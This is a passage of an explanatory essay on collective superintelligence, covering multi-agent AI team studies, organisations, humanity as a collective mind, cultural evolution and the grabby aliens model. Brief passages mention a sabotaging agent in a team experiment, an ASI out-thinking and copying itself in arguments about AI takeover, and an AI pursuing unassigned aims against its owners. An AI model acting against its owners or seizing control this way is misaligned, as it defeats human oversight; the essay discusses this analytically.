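Experiments with AI agents, AI models that act on their own to complete tasks, make it easier to separate the effect of organisation from the effect of extra labour. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compares single agents with teams given the same computing budget, across 260 configurations. On financial analysis, where agents could research different questions at once, the best kind of team had a success rate of 63%, compared with 35% for a single agent. On planning tasks from the video game Minecraft, where each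 step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, which had a success rate of 57%, and the worst kind of team had a rate of 17%.

The records of the planning tasks show why. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed doing. Their messages to each other took computing that a single agent would have used on the problem. A real company does not face quite this trade-off, since it can hire more people without taking time from those it already has. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents usually worsened results when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

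Teams of AI agents are also bad at using their best member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four AI models discuss test questions for four rounds and then vote. The teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member, and they fell short even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The models tended to compromise between the expert's answer and everybody else's, and larger teams compromised more. Compromising also meant that a member who tried to sabotage the team did little damage. Human teams usually do as well as an expert once they know who it is, so this weakness is not inevitable in groups.

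Adding members alone does not help much either. *Superminds Test* (2026) put difficult questions to MoltBook, a large online society of AI agents. Two leading models answering alone got 7.0% and 15.7% right, and the society did worse than either, partly because its agents rarely engaged with the questions. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a way to estimate how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. In some teams that number has an upper limit, so further agents eventually add almost nothing. A standard formula for averaging estimates shows how this can happen. If the errors of every pair of agents have a correlation of 0.1, a hundred agents are equivalent to only about nine independent ones, and even a million are equivalent to fewer than ten.

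Teams do better on work that divides well. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) measured how much faster teams finished programming and data tasks, and found that highly parallel tasks generally gained most from extra agents, as Amdahl's law predicts. Some models may also be better at teamwork than others. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scored models only on tasks they could solve alone when given all the information, and found that the teamwork scores of models with nearly equal general ability differed by up to 11 points.

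### Four hard cases

A chip maker approaches collective superintelligence in engineering but not in strategy. An advanced processor has tens of billions of transistors, and someone who placed one every second would need more than 600 years to place 20 billion. Engineers leave most of that placement to software, so part of this ability comes from their tools. But one person with the same software still could not design the chip, develop the manufacturing process and run the factory. Intel's thousands of excellent engineers did not prevent a strategic mistake in the 2000s, when the company turned down the chance to make the processor for the first iPhone. Its chief executive, Paul Otellini, later regretted the decision, because the phone sold vastly more than Intel had forecast.

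A stock market comes closer to making no mistakes that outsiders can spot. Very few people can reliably predict from public information that a large company's shares will rise 10% next month, because traders who knew that would buy the shares today and push up the price. When it prices shares, a market combines the knowledge of millions of people better than almost any of them could. Prices also react to news within a fraction of a second, but that speed comes from the traders' computers. A market has no goals, however, and cannot take on a new problem. The commenter who discussed share prices notes that nobody knows how to pay a market to design a nuclear power plant. A market is therefore a narrow form of collective intelligence and hardly an agent.

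A state at war can organise work on an enormous scale. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century. Katja Grace of AI Impacts uses the project as an example, and argues that we shouldn't expect a machine slightly smarter than one person to match such an effort. But a state's most important decisions may depend on one leader. In 1941 Soviet spies and diplomats repeatedly warned Stalin that Germany was about to invade, and he dismissed the warnings. The state had collected more information than any person could, but its strategy depended on his judgement. It approached collective superintelligence in production and intelligence-gathering, but was worse than many of its own officials at deciding what to believe.

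In a large scientific collaboration, thousands of people can check each other's work, and experiments show which ideas are right. In 2012, two teams, each with about 3,000 scientists, announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, a fundamental particle. No individual could have built the detectors or analysed the data, but the theory behind the particle came from six physicists working in three small groups in 1964. Such a collaboration approaches collective superintelligence in testing ideas. It may also come nearest of the four to quality superintelligence, because experiments can lead it to accept an idea its members would have voted against, though people still have to think of the idea.

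None of the four comes close to speed superintelligence, unless machines supply the speed. They also fall short of Bostrom's standard for collective superintelligence, as every present human group does. An organisation is superhuman at some work compared with one person who has the same tools, but at best equal to tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts.

### Whether companies are a precedent for ASI

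If organisations were superintelligences, they would be reassuring evidence about ASI, since people have lived with them for centuries. Grace takes a common argument that advanced AI would destroy humanity and replaces "AI" with "corporations". In the new version, corporations have goals that differ from human ones, and they are more capable than individuals, so they will eventually take control of the future. Corporations cause real problems, but few people expect them to end the world. Grace concludes that the original argument needs an account of what makes AI different.

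Arbital lists several differences between a corporation and an ASI. A corporation consists of people, most of whom would refuse to help it kill everybody. The people in rival companies and in the governments that regulate it think as fast as its own staff. An ASI could think much faster than its opponents and make copies of itself that cooperated perfectly. It could also enlarge a single mind to work on problems that can't be split among many workers. A company's limits are therefore a poor guide to an ASI's, and a company that handed its decisions to AI systems might no longer have those limits.

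## Whether humanity as a whole is superintelligent

No organisation meets Bostrom's standard for collective superintelligence, but humanity includes every organisation, as well as everybody's books, instruments and machines. Several writers think humanity as a whole has long been superintelligent.

According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research argued in a November 2025 talk that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, since all of these have abilities that individual people lack. One of his examples is Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. It gave line workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process, which helped them improve their own part of it.

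In *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful of Him?*, the economic historian Brad DeLong calls humanity an "anthology intelligence", a collective mind to which many people contribute. He sees no need to build a superintelligence: "We have it. It is us." Gossip, writing and bureaucracy let people divide up their thinking, and each generation adds to what earlier ones knew. DeLong is less sure that the result is wise, and wonders whether it only makes humanity "more powerfully superstupid".

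Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) give the most developed version of the argument in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*. They argue that human intelligence is already a collective property, and that past leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living together, such as larger primate groups, language, and later writing, law and bureaucracy. In their example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy as a whole, and the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". The three expect AI to develop in the same way, as a growing society of people and machines rather than one enormous mind.

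As part of their evidence, Evans and colleagues report that models trained only to reason accurately begin to simulate arguments between different points of view, and that strengthening these arguments improves the answers. This supports the idea that debate helps thinking, but it also shows that one model can supply both sides, which makes a society of separate minds look less necessary. They also mention MoltBook as an early glimpse of what a society of AI agents could become, although on difficult questions that society did worse than leading models answering alone.

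### The fishing spear that came back

In 1958 the economist Leonard Read argued that no single person knows how to make a pencil, because the cedar, graphite, lacquer and glue come from specialists who never meet. Futility Closet's *The Toaster Project* (2025) describes how a student, Thomas Thwaites, tried to build a toaster from raw materials in 2009. His toaster cost about £1,200, compared with £3.94 for the one he copied. It worked for about five seconds, even though he had smelted the iron in a microwave oven that he could not have built himself.

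Thwaites might have done better with more time, but researchers who study cultural evolution argue that some techniques are beyond any individual. In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue that societies produce techniques no one could recreate alone in a lifetime, and that people can use them without knowing why they work. New techniques come from lucky accidents, small improvements and combinations of existing ideas. For example, at least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, who usually get the credit.

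This process can also reverse, as it did among the Inughuit of far north-west Greenland. According to *Introducing the North Water*, by the early nineteenth century they no longer had kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters, which are fishing spears with several prongs. The Inuit leister has two barbed outer prongs that curve towards a shorter central point, so its inventors had to solve several separate problems. The Inughuit had salmon and reindeer in their territory but no longer had the tools to hunt them. One visitor counted 140 people in the 1850s, and another counted only about a hundred in the early 1860s.

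Around that time, about 16 people from Baffin Island in Canada joined them. *Living in an oasis* traces the journey to a man named Qillarsuaq, who had fled north after two killings. The newcomers taught the Inughuit to spear salmon, shoot with bows, build kayaks, and make snow houses with long entrance tunnels. One of them was still alive in 1903 and described the lessons to the explorer Knud Rasmussen.

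The Inughuit were presumably as intelligent before the lessons as afterwards. Yet several generations of skilled hunters, who had good reason to want a better way of catching fish, had not reinvented a tool that a handful of visitors could teach them. The case does not show why the tools disappeared. One possible reason is that the population was small, and Henrich has a model of how small populations could lose tools.

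In the model, everybody in a new generation copies the most skilled person in the previous one. Most learners end up worse than their teacher, but a lucky or inventive one may end up better. If the average learner falls α points short, β measures how much learners vary, and *N* is the number of learners, the expected change in the best person's skill is:

change per generation = β × ln(*N*) − α

Suppose β is 2. The table shows the change when the average learner falls 12 points short of the teacher, and when better teaching reduces the gap to 8 points.

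| Number of learners | Change with ordinary teaching (α = 12) | Change with better teaching (α = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −6.0 | −2.0 |
| 100 | −2.8 | +1.2 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | +5.8 |
| 1,000,000 | +15.6 | +19.6 |

With ordinary teaching, a group needs about 400 learners to keep the skill from declining, but with better teaching it needs only about 55. Writing, schools and printing therefore have some of the same effect as a larger population.

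Henrich's model makes strong assumptions, including that everybody can identify the best teacher. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) tested it under more conservative assumptions and found that it largely held up, but that a later model, which adapts Henrich's to explain when modern human behaviour emerged, did not.

Laboratory experiments also support the basic idea. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) describes one in which volunteers learned to tie climbing knots or edit photos from the previous "generation" of volunteers. Some had access to more teachers than others did. By the last generation, the worst performer among those with more teachers was better than the best performer among those with fewer.

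### Collective stupidity

The network scientist Petter Holme replied to Evans and colleagues in March 2026 with *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He accepts that collective intelligence may have brought humanity to its present state of knowledge, but adds that groups can also make people stupider. If the two effects now cancel out, neither people nor societies of AI agents will get much further. Holme does not claim to know whether they do, but he wants researchers to find out before they go ahead. He also wants them to stop basing arguments on analogies between AI and human society, because AI may soon develop in ways that no longer resemble human society.

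Holme's main evidence is that academic science produces less and less for the money spent on it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* goes further and estimates that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists rose by roughly the same factor, so total progress would have been no faster. The commenter blames poor organisation, since researchers can't read most of what others discover.

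Another commenter, who worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, thinks the easy discoveries came first. The early graphene experiments were simple enough for many laboratories to do. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking several flawless sheets, wiring them up and destroying the surface they had been built on. This commenter also doubts that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to the size it was in the 1700s.

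Whichever explanation is right, diminishing returns limit how fast humanity improves but don't reduce its existing lead over any one person. Knowledge can keep growing even if each scientist adds a thousandth as much as before. Mathematics has also not hit Holme's wall. Eight months after his post, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in a form that computers could check step by step.

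### One person, the Stone Age and the present

Humanity is clearly a superintelligence compared with one person who has no tools and nobody to learn from. It can do almost anything that person can do, if only by having a similar person do it. The exceptions are tasks that need a single quick mind, such as catching a falling cup or holding a conversation. Humanity can also cure infections, predict eclipses and land on the Moon. Muthukrishna and Henrich note that many explorers died in unfamiliar places because they lacked the local people's knowledge, even though their brains were just as large.

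The gap between humanity and an individual narrows if the individual has a modern education and modern tools. Humanity, like a company, can compose music only as well as its best composer. But it remains far ahead at work that people can divide among themselves or that takes longer than a lifetime.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom instead compares humanity today with humanity in the Pleistocene, the period that ended about 12,000 years ago. The world's population has grown at least a thousandfold since then. On that basis alone, he writes, humanity's present collective intelligence could be regarded as "approaching superintelligence relative to a Pleistocene baseline", though he does not say it has reached that threshold. The population figure is reasonable. LibreTexts' *Doom and Gloom* contrasts 6 million hunter-gatherers with a modern population of 6 billion, and there are now about 8 billion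 people.

Ability does not grow in proportion to population. In Henrich's model, multiplying the number of learners by 1,000 adds only 6.9β to the change in skill. But it adds that amount in every generation, so a large population keeps pulling further ahead of a small one. Comparing population sizes also understates the difference between the Pleistocene and today. Pleistocene people lived in scattered groups and could learn from only a tiny fraction of the others, while a student today can learn from people on every continent, including many who died centuries ago. Bostrom suggests that language, and perhaps cities, writing and printing, gave humanity boosts of similar importance.

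With those advantages included, there is a good case that humanity today is a superintelligence relative to Stone Age humanity. Stone Age people would still do better at some tasks, since much of their knowledge of particular animals, plants and places has been lost. But there may not be many such tasks, because humanity today includes hunters who can track antelope and archaeologists who can make stone axes.

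Humanity cannot be a superintelligence relative to itself. Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence also rules out today's humanity, because it requires a system to vastly outperform every cognitive system of the early twenty-first century, and humanity is one of those systems. Like the fixed date of 2010 that Genewein and colleagues chose, this fixed period keeps the standard from rising. Humanity in 2100 might therefore qualify relative to humanity today, even if it seemed ordinary to the people living in it.

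### Eight billion people with no common plan

All these comparisons treat humanity as one thing that performs tasks, but it rarely acts as one. A person torn between two jobs eventually takes one, whereas humanity can pursue two incompatible aims at once, with some people working to undo what others are doing. In 2024 governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces, largely for protection against each other. The Legg-Hutter score cannot be calculated for something that does not choose actions. Bostrom's 1998 objection to counting the scientific community as an intellect applies even more strongly to humanity.

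One reply is that humanity can be more or less unified. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign against smallpox, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported despite the Cold War. By 1980 the disease was gone. In that campaign, humanity behaved much like an agent with a goal. It could presumably do so more often if people agreed more often, but a test of what humanity could do if everybody agreed would not measure humanity as it is.

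Weyl avoids the problem by defining intelligence less by whether a system completes tasks as a human would than by whether it monitors itself and responds to new information. He also stresses common knowledge, which is information that everyone knows everyone else has. In *The Emperor's New Clothes*, each person can see that the emperor is naked, but the crowd can act on it only after a child laughs in public. By this standard, a well-run town might qualify more easily than humanity does. Weyl himself argues that social media and censorship are eroding common knowledge.

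The objection succeeds if a superintelligence has to be an agent. The definition used here requires only cognitive ability, so humanity can still qualify, though we should not expect it to behave like a very clever person.

### An extra fishing boat

Lack of unity also makes humanity worse at some tasks. Suppose 100 people each own one boat on a lake. A second boat would earn its owner £100 a day but reduce the other owners' earnings by £2 each, or £198 in total. Each owner gains by launching a second boat, so they keep launching them until few fish are left. One person who owned all the boats would leave the extra ones ashore. A hundred intelligent people can therefore manage a lake worse than one of them would alone. Overfishing in international waters and the burning of fossil fuels follow a similar pattern.

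A society can also commit too early to one solution. Henrich and Muthukrishna point out that electric cars made up more than a third of the cars manufactured in the United States in 1900. Ford's Model T, launched in 1908, was cheaper and had a longer range, and electric cars nearly vanished from American roads for a century. When everybody can copy the current best design, few people keep working on one that is worse now but might eventually be better. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) found in a computer-based experiment that large, partly connected populations were best at producing complex innovations. A coordinated agent could deliberately keep several designs in development.

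Specialisation also makes coordination harder. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, 2022) models people whose brains have a fixed capacity. If each person can learn 100 units and there are 20 subjects, a specialist can learn 100 units of one subject, while a generalist can learn only five of each. Specialists know far more between them than generalists do, but they have less in common, so they find it harder to communicate and agree on goals. Departments, firms and regional governments reduce this problem.

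People can often avoid such failures. In 1517 the Swiss village of Törbel ruled that nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, and the pasture survived for centuries. The rule worked because the villagers could count the cows and fine owners who sent too many. Humanity as a whole has few institutions that can monitor people and penalize them in this way.

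These failures also count against humanity only if the reference group would do better. An unaided individual could not stop overfishing in the Pacific. But one sensible person with authority over every fleet might set better limits than the world's governments do, even though humanity as a whole knows much more about fish. Humanity's lead over an individual is therefore larger in discovering and making things than in deciding what to do with them.

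### Knowledge, labour and luck

Much of what humanity achieves comes from stored knowledge, such as medical textbooks, and from an enormous amount of work, such as digging, neither of which is itself intelligence. A fair test of intelligence would let a single person read the textbooks, which would remove part of humanity's lead over that person.

Some of that knowledge did not come from understanding. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People learned to make it edible by extensive soaking and toasting, although the amounts of cyanide that cause long-term harm are too small to taste. ASU News' *Can technology improve even though people don’t understand what they are doing?* (2019) describes an experiment in which volunteers moved weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster, then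 passed their best designs to the next person. The wheels got faster, but the volunteers' understanding of them did not improve. When volunteers could also pass on their theories, later volunteers tried a narrower range of designs, which kept them from finding better ones.

This resembles natural selection, which produced the eye without any intelligence. It is also a very inefficient way to learn. Humanity would probably do badly on Chollet's measure, which favours learning from little experience. The first wheeled carts appeared about 5,500 years ago. If an average of a million people were alive at any time in the 100,000 years before that, humanity had 100 billion years of experience before it built one, though many of those people would have had no use for a cart.

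Henrich and Muthukrishna reply that culture also changes how people think. Some societies traditionally counted "one, two, three, many". A child who has learned modern numerals, fractions and algebra can solve problems that the cleverest adults in such a society could not have solved. Numerals are stored knowledge, but learning to use them helps a child reason better about quantities she has never met before. Education also raises scores on intelligence tests, including on problems that nobody taught the pupils to solve.

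Derex and Boyd's experiment supports both sides. Individual reasoning was important for innovation, but groups made objects that were more complex than any isolated person could make in the same time. The groups also worked more hours in total, so some of their advantage came from extra labour.

Humanity outperforms an individual partly because it is more intelligent and partly because it has more resources, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. Even a genius working alone with the same library could not check every claim in it, let alone run all the experiments that would add to it. But humanity's thinking need not include any step that a person could not understand, so humanity may be a collective superintelligence without being a quality superintelligence.

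### Whether AI is one of humanity's tools

An article published by The Conversation in 2013 argued that we should compare AI with humanity's collective intelligence, including all its tools, rather than with a single brain. It treated AI as the latest in a series of inventions that includes the abacus and the printing press. Any improvement in AI would therefore improve humanity, so machines would be much less likely to surpass it. The article also predicted that engineers would build machines for tasks that people do badly, but they have since built many for tasks that people do well, including writing and programming.

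If AI counts as a tool, Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is one of humanity's achievements. An AI system could then never surpass humanity by much, because humanity could always use the system's answers. In practice, people do not always use their best tool well, as the official hurricane forecasts showed. Counting AI as a tool also stops making sense once a system pursues aims that no human gave it, because it could then work against its owners as a rival.

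If AI does not count, humanity's abilities are roughly those it had before modern AI models, and the outcome of the comparison is less certain. AI systems have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. But they still depend on people to build their chips, supply their electricity and carry out most physical experiments, all of which humanity did before such systems existed. Humanity alone therefore still has far broader abilities than AI alone, though its lead is shrinking.

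AI is not fully separate from humanity, however. Evans and colleagues describe language models as trained on the accumulated output of human social thinking. If we leave AI out of humanity's intelligence because it is a separate mind, we could equally ask what AI would know without the books people wrote. Evans and colleagues also expect most future work to come from mixed groups, such as one person directing many AI agents or one AI system serving many people. It may be impossible to say how much of such a group's intelligence is human.

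## The grabby aliens estimate of the distance to expanding civilisations

Humanity may also have rivals from beyond Earth. Nobody has found any, although a civilisation would have had plenty of time to spread across the Milky Way. The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, and even slow spacecraft could cross it in roughly 100 million years. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 where everybody was, and people still disagree about the answer.

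Expanding civilisations may exist but be very far away. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tries to calculate how far. Its model concerns "grabby" civilisations, which expand fast, last long, visibly change the space they control, and prevent others from arising there. Quiet civilisations, which include humanity so far, either do not expand fast, do not last long, or make no visible change.

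Hanson and colleagues assume that advanced life requires several very unlikely steps. If so, most of it should appear far in the future, on planets that last much longer than Earth, which makes humans surprisingly early. Grabby civilisations would explain this, because once they fill the universe, they leave no empty regions where others could arise. Critics have questioned nearly every part of this argument.

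### Hard steps

A hard step is a stage in the evolution of advanced life whose expected waiting time exceeds a planet's habitable lifetime. The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the idea in 1983, and his candidates included the origin of the genetic code. Suppose advanced life needs two hard steps, one after the other, and each takes 100 billion years on average. A planet that stays habitable for 5 billion years has a 0.12% chance of completing both. One that stays habitable for 10 billion years has a 0.47% chance, which is nearly four times as high for twice the time. In general, with *n* hard steps,

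chance of completing them all by time T ∝ T^*n*

With six hard steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64, and ten times as long gives a million times the chance.

Cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953, with cells in place of planets. Human cancer typically requires six or seven rare mutations in one cell, and any one cell is extremely unlikely to acquire them all in a lifetime. But a person has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40% of people develop cancer. The risk rises as a power of age, as the model predicts.

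The model implies that on the rare planets that complete every hard step in time, each step takes the same time on average, however hard it is. On these planets, a step that normally takes 10 trillion years takes no longer on average than one that normally takes 100 billion, because planets where either took too long did not complete every step in time. The time left after the last step has the same average length, so *n* steps divide the habitable period into *n* + 1 parts of equal average length.

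This gives a way to estimate *n* from Earth's history. Hanson and colleagues take Earth's habitable period to be about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. Dividing 5.4 by 1.1 gives 4.9 parts, or 3.9 hard steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and the same calculation with 0.4 gives 12.5 hard steps. Because the date of the first life is uncertain, the second estimate could be anywhere from 6 to 26. Neither estimate is precise, since each depends on the length of a single period on a single planet. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

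### Whether there were any hard steps

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there were no hard steps. The main reason to believe in them is that some essential innovations seem to have happened only once. The most popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for why each seems unique.

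The evidence of other origins may have vanished. Plants and algae got their ability to photosynthesise from a cell that took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. But the ancestors of an amoeba called *Paulinella* took in a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*. If these species had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today would know about this second origin.

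The first success at an evolutionary step can also prevent later ones. The first organisms to release oxygen may have outcompeted any later ones that were still evolving the necessary chemistry. Their oxygen also destroyed the conditions in which life had first formed, so life could not easily have begun again.

Mills and colleagues argue that humans arrived late in Earth's habitable period because the environment could not support them sooner. People can live permanently only where there is more than about half of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of Earth's history. Keeping a fire alight in the open takes even more oxygen, about 88% of today's level.

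Hanson and colleagues' method can allow for such delays, but they reduce the estimate of *n*. With 1.1 billion of Earth's 5.4 billion habitable years remaining, the estimate is about four hard steps if there was no delay. It falls to about two if Earth spent 2 billion years just waiting for oxygen, and to zero if it spent all 4.3 billion years so far waiting.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved hard steps. The build-up of oxygen might have been unlikely, in which case some hard steps would be geological instead of biological. Telescopes may eventually settle the matter, because if there were no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Without hard steps, humanity's early arrival would be much less puzzling, but advanced life should also be common, which would make it harder to explain why we see no sign of it.

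### Why humans look early

The universe is 13.8 billion years old, which is young compared with the lifetimes of most stars. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly 2,000 times as long. If advanced life requires three hard steps, a planet that stays habitable 100 times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce it. Nearly all advanced life should then arise on such planets, mostly in the distant future.

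Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of advanced life should appear after today under a wide range of assumptions. The result is much weaker if planets do not stay habitable for long. With six hard steps and planets habitable for at most 10 billion years, roughly the Sun's lifetime, up to 11% of advanced life could appear before humans. Humans would still be early in that case, but not early enough to need a special explanation.

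The astronomer David Kipping prefers to explain the puzzle with such a limit. *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, quotes his view that M dwarfs, the small, dim stars that live longest, are not habitable. A planet must orbit close to such a star to stay warm, so one side may always face the star, and flares may strip away the planet's atmosphere.

Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection assumes advanced life has to develop much as it did on Earth. Many planets seem to be covered in ocean, where most of these problems would matter less. Long-lived planets also have such an advantage when *n* is high that the puzzle remains unless small stars are almost entirely unsuitable. Nobody yet knows whether they are, but if so, the case for grabby civilisations is much weaker.

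### A deadline for newcomers

In the model, grabby civilisations begin at random places, and the chance that one has begun in a given region rises as time to the power *n*. They all expand at the same speed until they meet. No new grabby civilisation can begin inside territory that another already controls.

The simulation scatters up to 100 million possible starting points through a box of space and gives each a date. It then works through them from earliest to latest and deletes any that an earlier civilisation would already have reached.

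For example, suppose that all civilisations expand at half the speed of light, and ignore the expansion of space. Civilisation A begins 10 billion years after the Big Bang. Civilisation B would begin one billion light-years away at 13 billion years, but A reaches that place at 12 billion, so B never exists. Civilisation C begins at 14 billion years, four billion light-years from A. By then A has spread only two billion light-years, so C survives, and the two meet at 16 billion years.

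As expanding civilisations fill the universe, the simulation deletes nearly every late starting point. A civilisation that begins in empty space must begin before the deadline, even if its planet would have stayed habitable for another trillion years. The deadline applies to every kind of life, so this explanation doesn't depend on which planets are suitable.

Hanson and colleagues support their assumption about expansion with examples from Earth, where species and cultures have tended to spread into empty territory when they could. Those that spread also leave more descendants than those that stay put. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of civilisations would expand across galaxies, but these few would eventually occupy most of the space.

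### Humanity's date as a sample

The model also needs a birth rate for grabby civilisations, which Hanson and colleagues estimate from the present date. They assume that humans have some chance of starting a grabby civilisation within about ten million years, and that our place and time are not unusual for such a beginning. They can then treat the present date as roughly a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations begin, even if humans never expand.

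A single draw can give a rough idea of the typical value. Someone who knows only that one marathon runner finished in four hours can be fairly sure that the typical time is not 20 minutes or three days. Similarly, Hanson and colleagues say that humanity's date determines the birth rate to within roughly a factor of two, provided that *n* is at least 3.

But this assumes that we are typical, which is part of what the model is supposed to explain. Overcoming Bias' *How Far To Grabby Aliens?* defends the assumption by arguing that if civilisations were so rare that nobody else would ever colonise this region, ours should not have appeared so early. Alternatively, humans may be alone and have appeared early by luck. Choosing between these explanations requires a rule for drawing conclusions from one's own existence, and philosophers disagree about which rule to use.

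Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin, then creates one person if it lands heads and ten if it lands tails. How likely a created person should think tails is depends on which assumption they use. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Since somebody exists either way, the probability of tails stays at one half. Under the self-indication assumption, they reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who might have existed, which makes tails ten times as likely as heads.

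Tristan Cook rebuilt the grabby aliens model and tried it with both the self-indication assumption and the self-sampling assumption. With the self-indication assumption, it is almost certain that many grabby civilisations lie within the part of the universe that humanity could eventually affect. With the self-sampling assumption, which Hanson and colleagues implicitly use, Cook was about 85% confident that there are none. Humans would be typical even without any aliens if there were few hard steps and planets did not stay habitable for long.

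Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias, in *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, that this result follows from Cook's starting assumptions. Cook's three starting distributions for *n* have medians of 0, 1 and 3, all well below 6. His main distribution for the longest time a planet can stay habitable has a median of about 10 billion years, whereas Hanson puts the actual median lifetime of planets at 5 trillion years.

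Cook also tried a median of 500 billion years, and the calculation still lowered it to 7 billion. Hanson objects that 60% of the probability in that result belongs to cases with fewer than one grabby civilisation in a volume the size of the observable universe. Civilisations that rare would not create a deadline, and without a deadline, only a short limit on planets' lifetimes can explain why we live on a planet as young as Earth.

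The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Hanson accepts that humanity could have appeared when it did because there were few hard steps or because planets are short-lived, rather than because of a deadline. Cook finds that anyone certain that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life should expect grabby civilisations even under the self-sampling assumption. Evidence about those planets would therefore be more useful than further argument about the coin.

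### Why fast expanders are invisible

In the simulations, grabby civilisations control between a third and a half of the universe at the average date when a new one begins. Yet astronomers see no sign of them, which Overcoming Bias' *Why We Can't See Grabby Aliens* attributes to a selection effect.

If a civilisation began a billion light-years away and expands at half the speed of light, its light takes one billion years to reach us and its frontier takes two billion. We can see it from an unoccupied Earth only if it began between one and two billion years ago. If it began later, its light has not arrived yet, and if it began earlier, its members are already here and humans probably never evolved. The table does not account for the expansion of space.

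| Speed of expansion | When it must have begun for us to see it | Length of that period |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 1 to 10 billion years ago | 9 billion years |
| 50% | 1 to 2 billion years ago | 1 billion years |
| 90% | 1 to 1.11 billion years ago | 110 million years |
| 99% | 1 to 1.01 billion years ago | 10 million years |

We would probably see some grabby civilisations if they expanded slowly, but if they expand at nearly the speed of light, almost any that we could see would have reached us already. Hanson and colleagues find that the absence of visible civilisations is strong evidence against speeds below about a third of light speed, and they conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half of light speed. Even half may be too slow, because in their simulation with that speed and *n* = 6, at least three quarters of grabby civilisations could already see another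 when they began.

A visible civilisation would also be very hard to miss. If the one in the example expands at half light speed and began 1.4 billion years ago, it would now cover nearly 30 degrees of the sky, about 60 times the width of the Moon. It would look smaller than the Moon only if it began in the last eight million years of the billion-year period in the table, so that its earliest light was only just reaching us. The chance of that is less than 1%, so using bigger telescopes to search for grabby civilisations that look tiny is unlikely to help.

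Kipping objects that no experiment could disprove the existence of aliens who expand at nearly the speed of light. He has a point, because the sky would look just as empty if there were no grabby civilisations, so only someone who already believes they exist can treat an empty sky as evidence that they are fast.

Hanson and colleagues allow that grabby civilisations might change the look of their territory so slightly that astronomers have not noticed yet. In that case, the expansion could be much slower. This version of the model is easier to test because the borders would form long circular arcs across the sky, which astronomers could look for.

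### How far apart they are

After estimating all three parameters, Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations now control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, and that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humanity's descendants also expand, they could meet another civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years.

The paper gives figures for two particular simulations. Each range covers the middle half of the results.

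| | *n* = 6, half light speed | *n* = 12, three quarters of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| When grabby civilisations begin, in billions of years after the Big Bang | 15.3 to 21.2 | 13.5 to 16.0 |
| Time from then until the first meeting | 490 million to 2.2 billion years | 190 to 880 million years |
| Share of the universe still empty | 32 to 83% | 29 to 81% |

Humanity appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, which places it among the earliest quarter of civilisations in the first simulation. The deadline therefore makes humans much less unusual, but not quite average. Unlike us, many of the later civilisations see others in their sky when they begin.

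Durham University's *Scientists’ model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021) puts the wait at roughly a billion years. Overcoming Bias reported the same median from an earlier simulation with one spatial dimension, along with a one-in-ten chance of a meeting within about 250 million years. These figures all give the time until two expanding frontiers meet. If humans did not expand, the wait would be roughly twice as long, because the other civilisation would have to cover the whole distance.

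Hanson and colleagues measure territory in galaxies because space itself is expanding, while the number of galaxies stays roughly the same. To turn galaxies into a distance, we need to know how many there are in a given volume:

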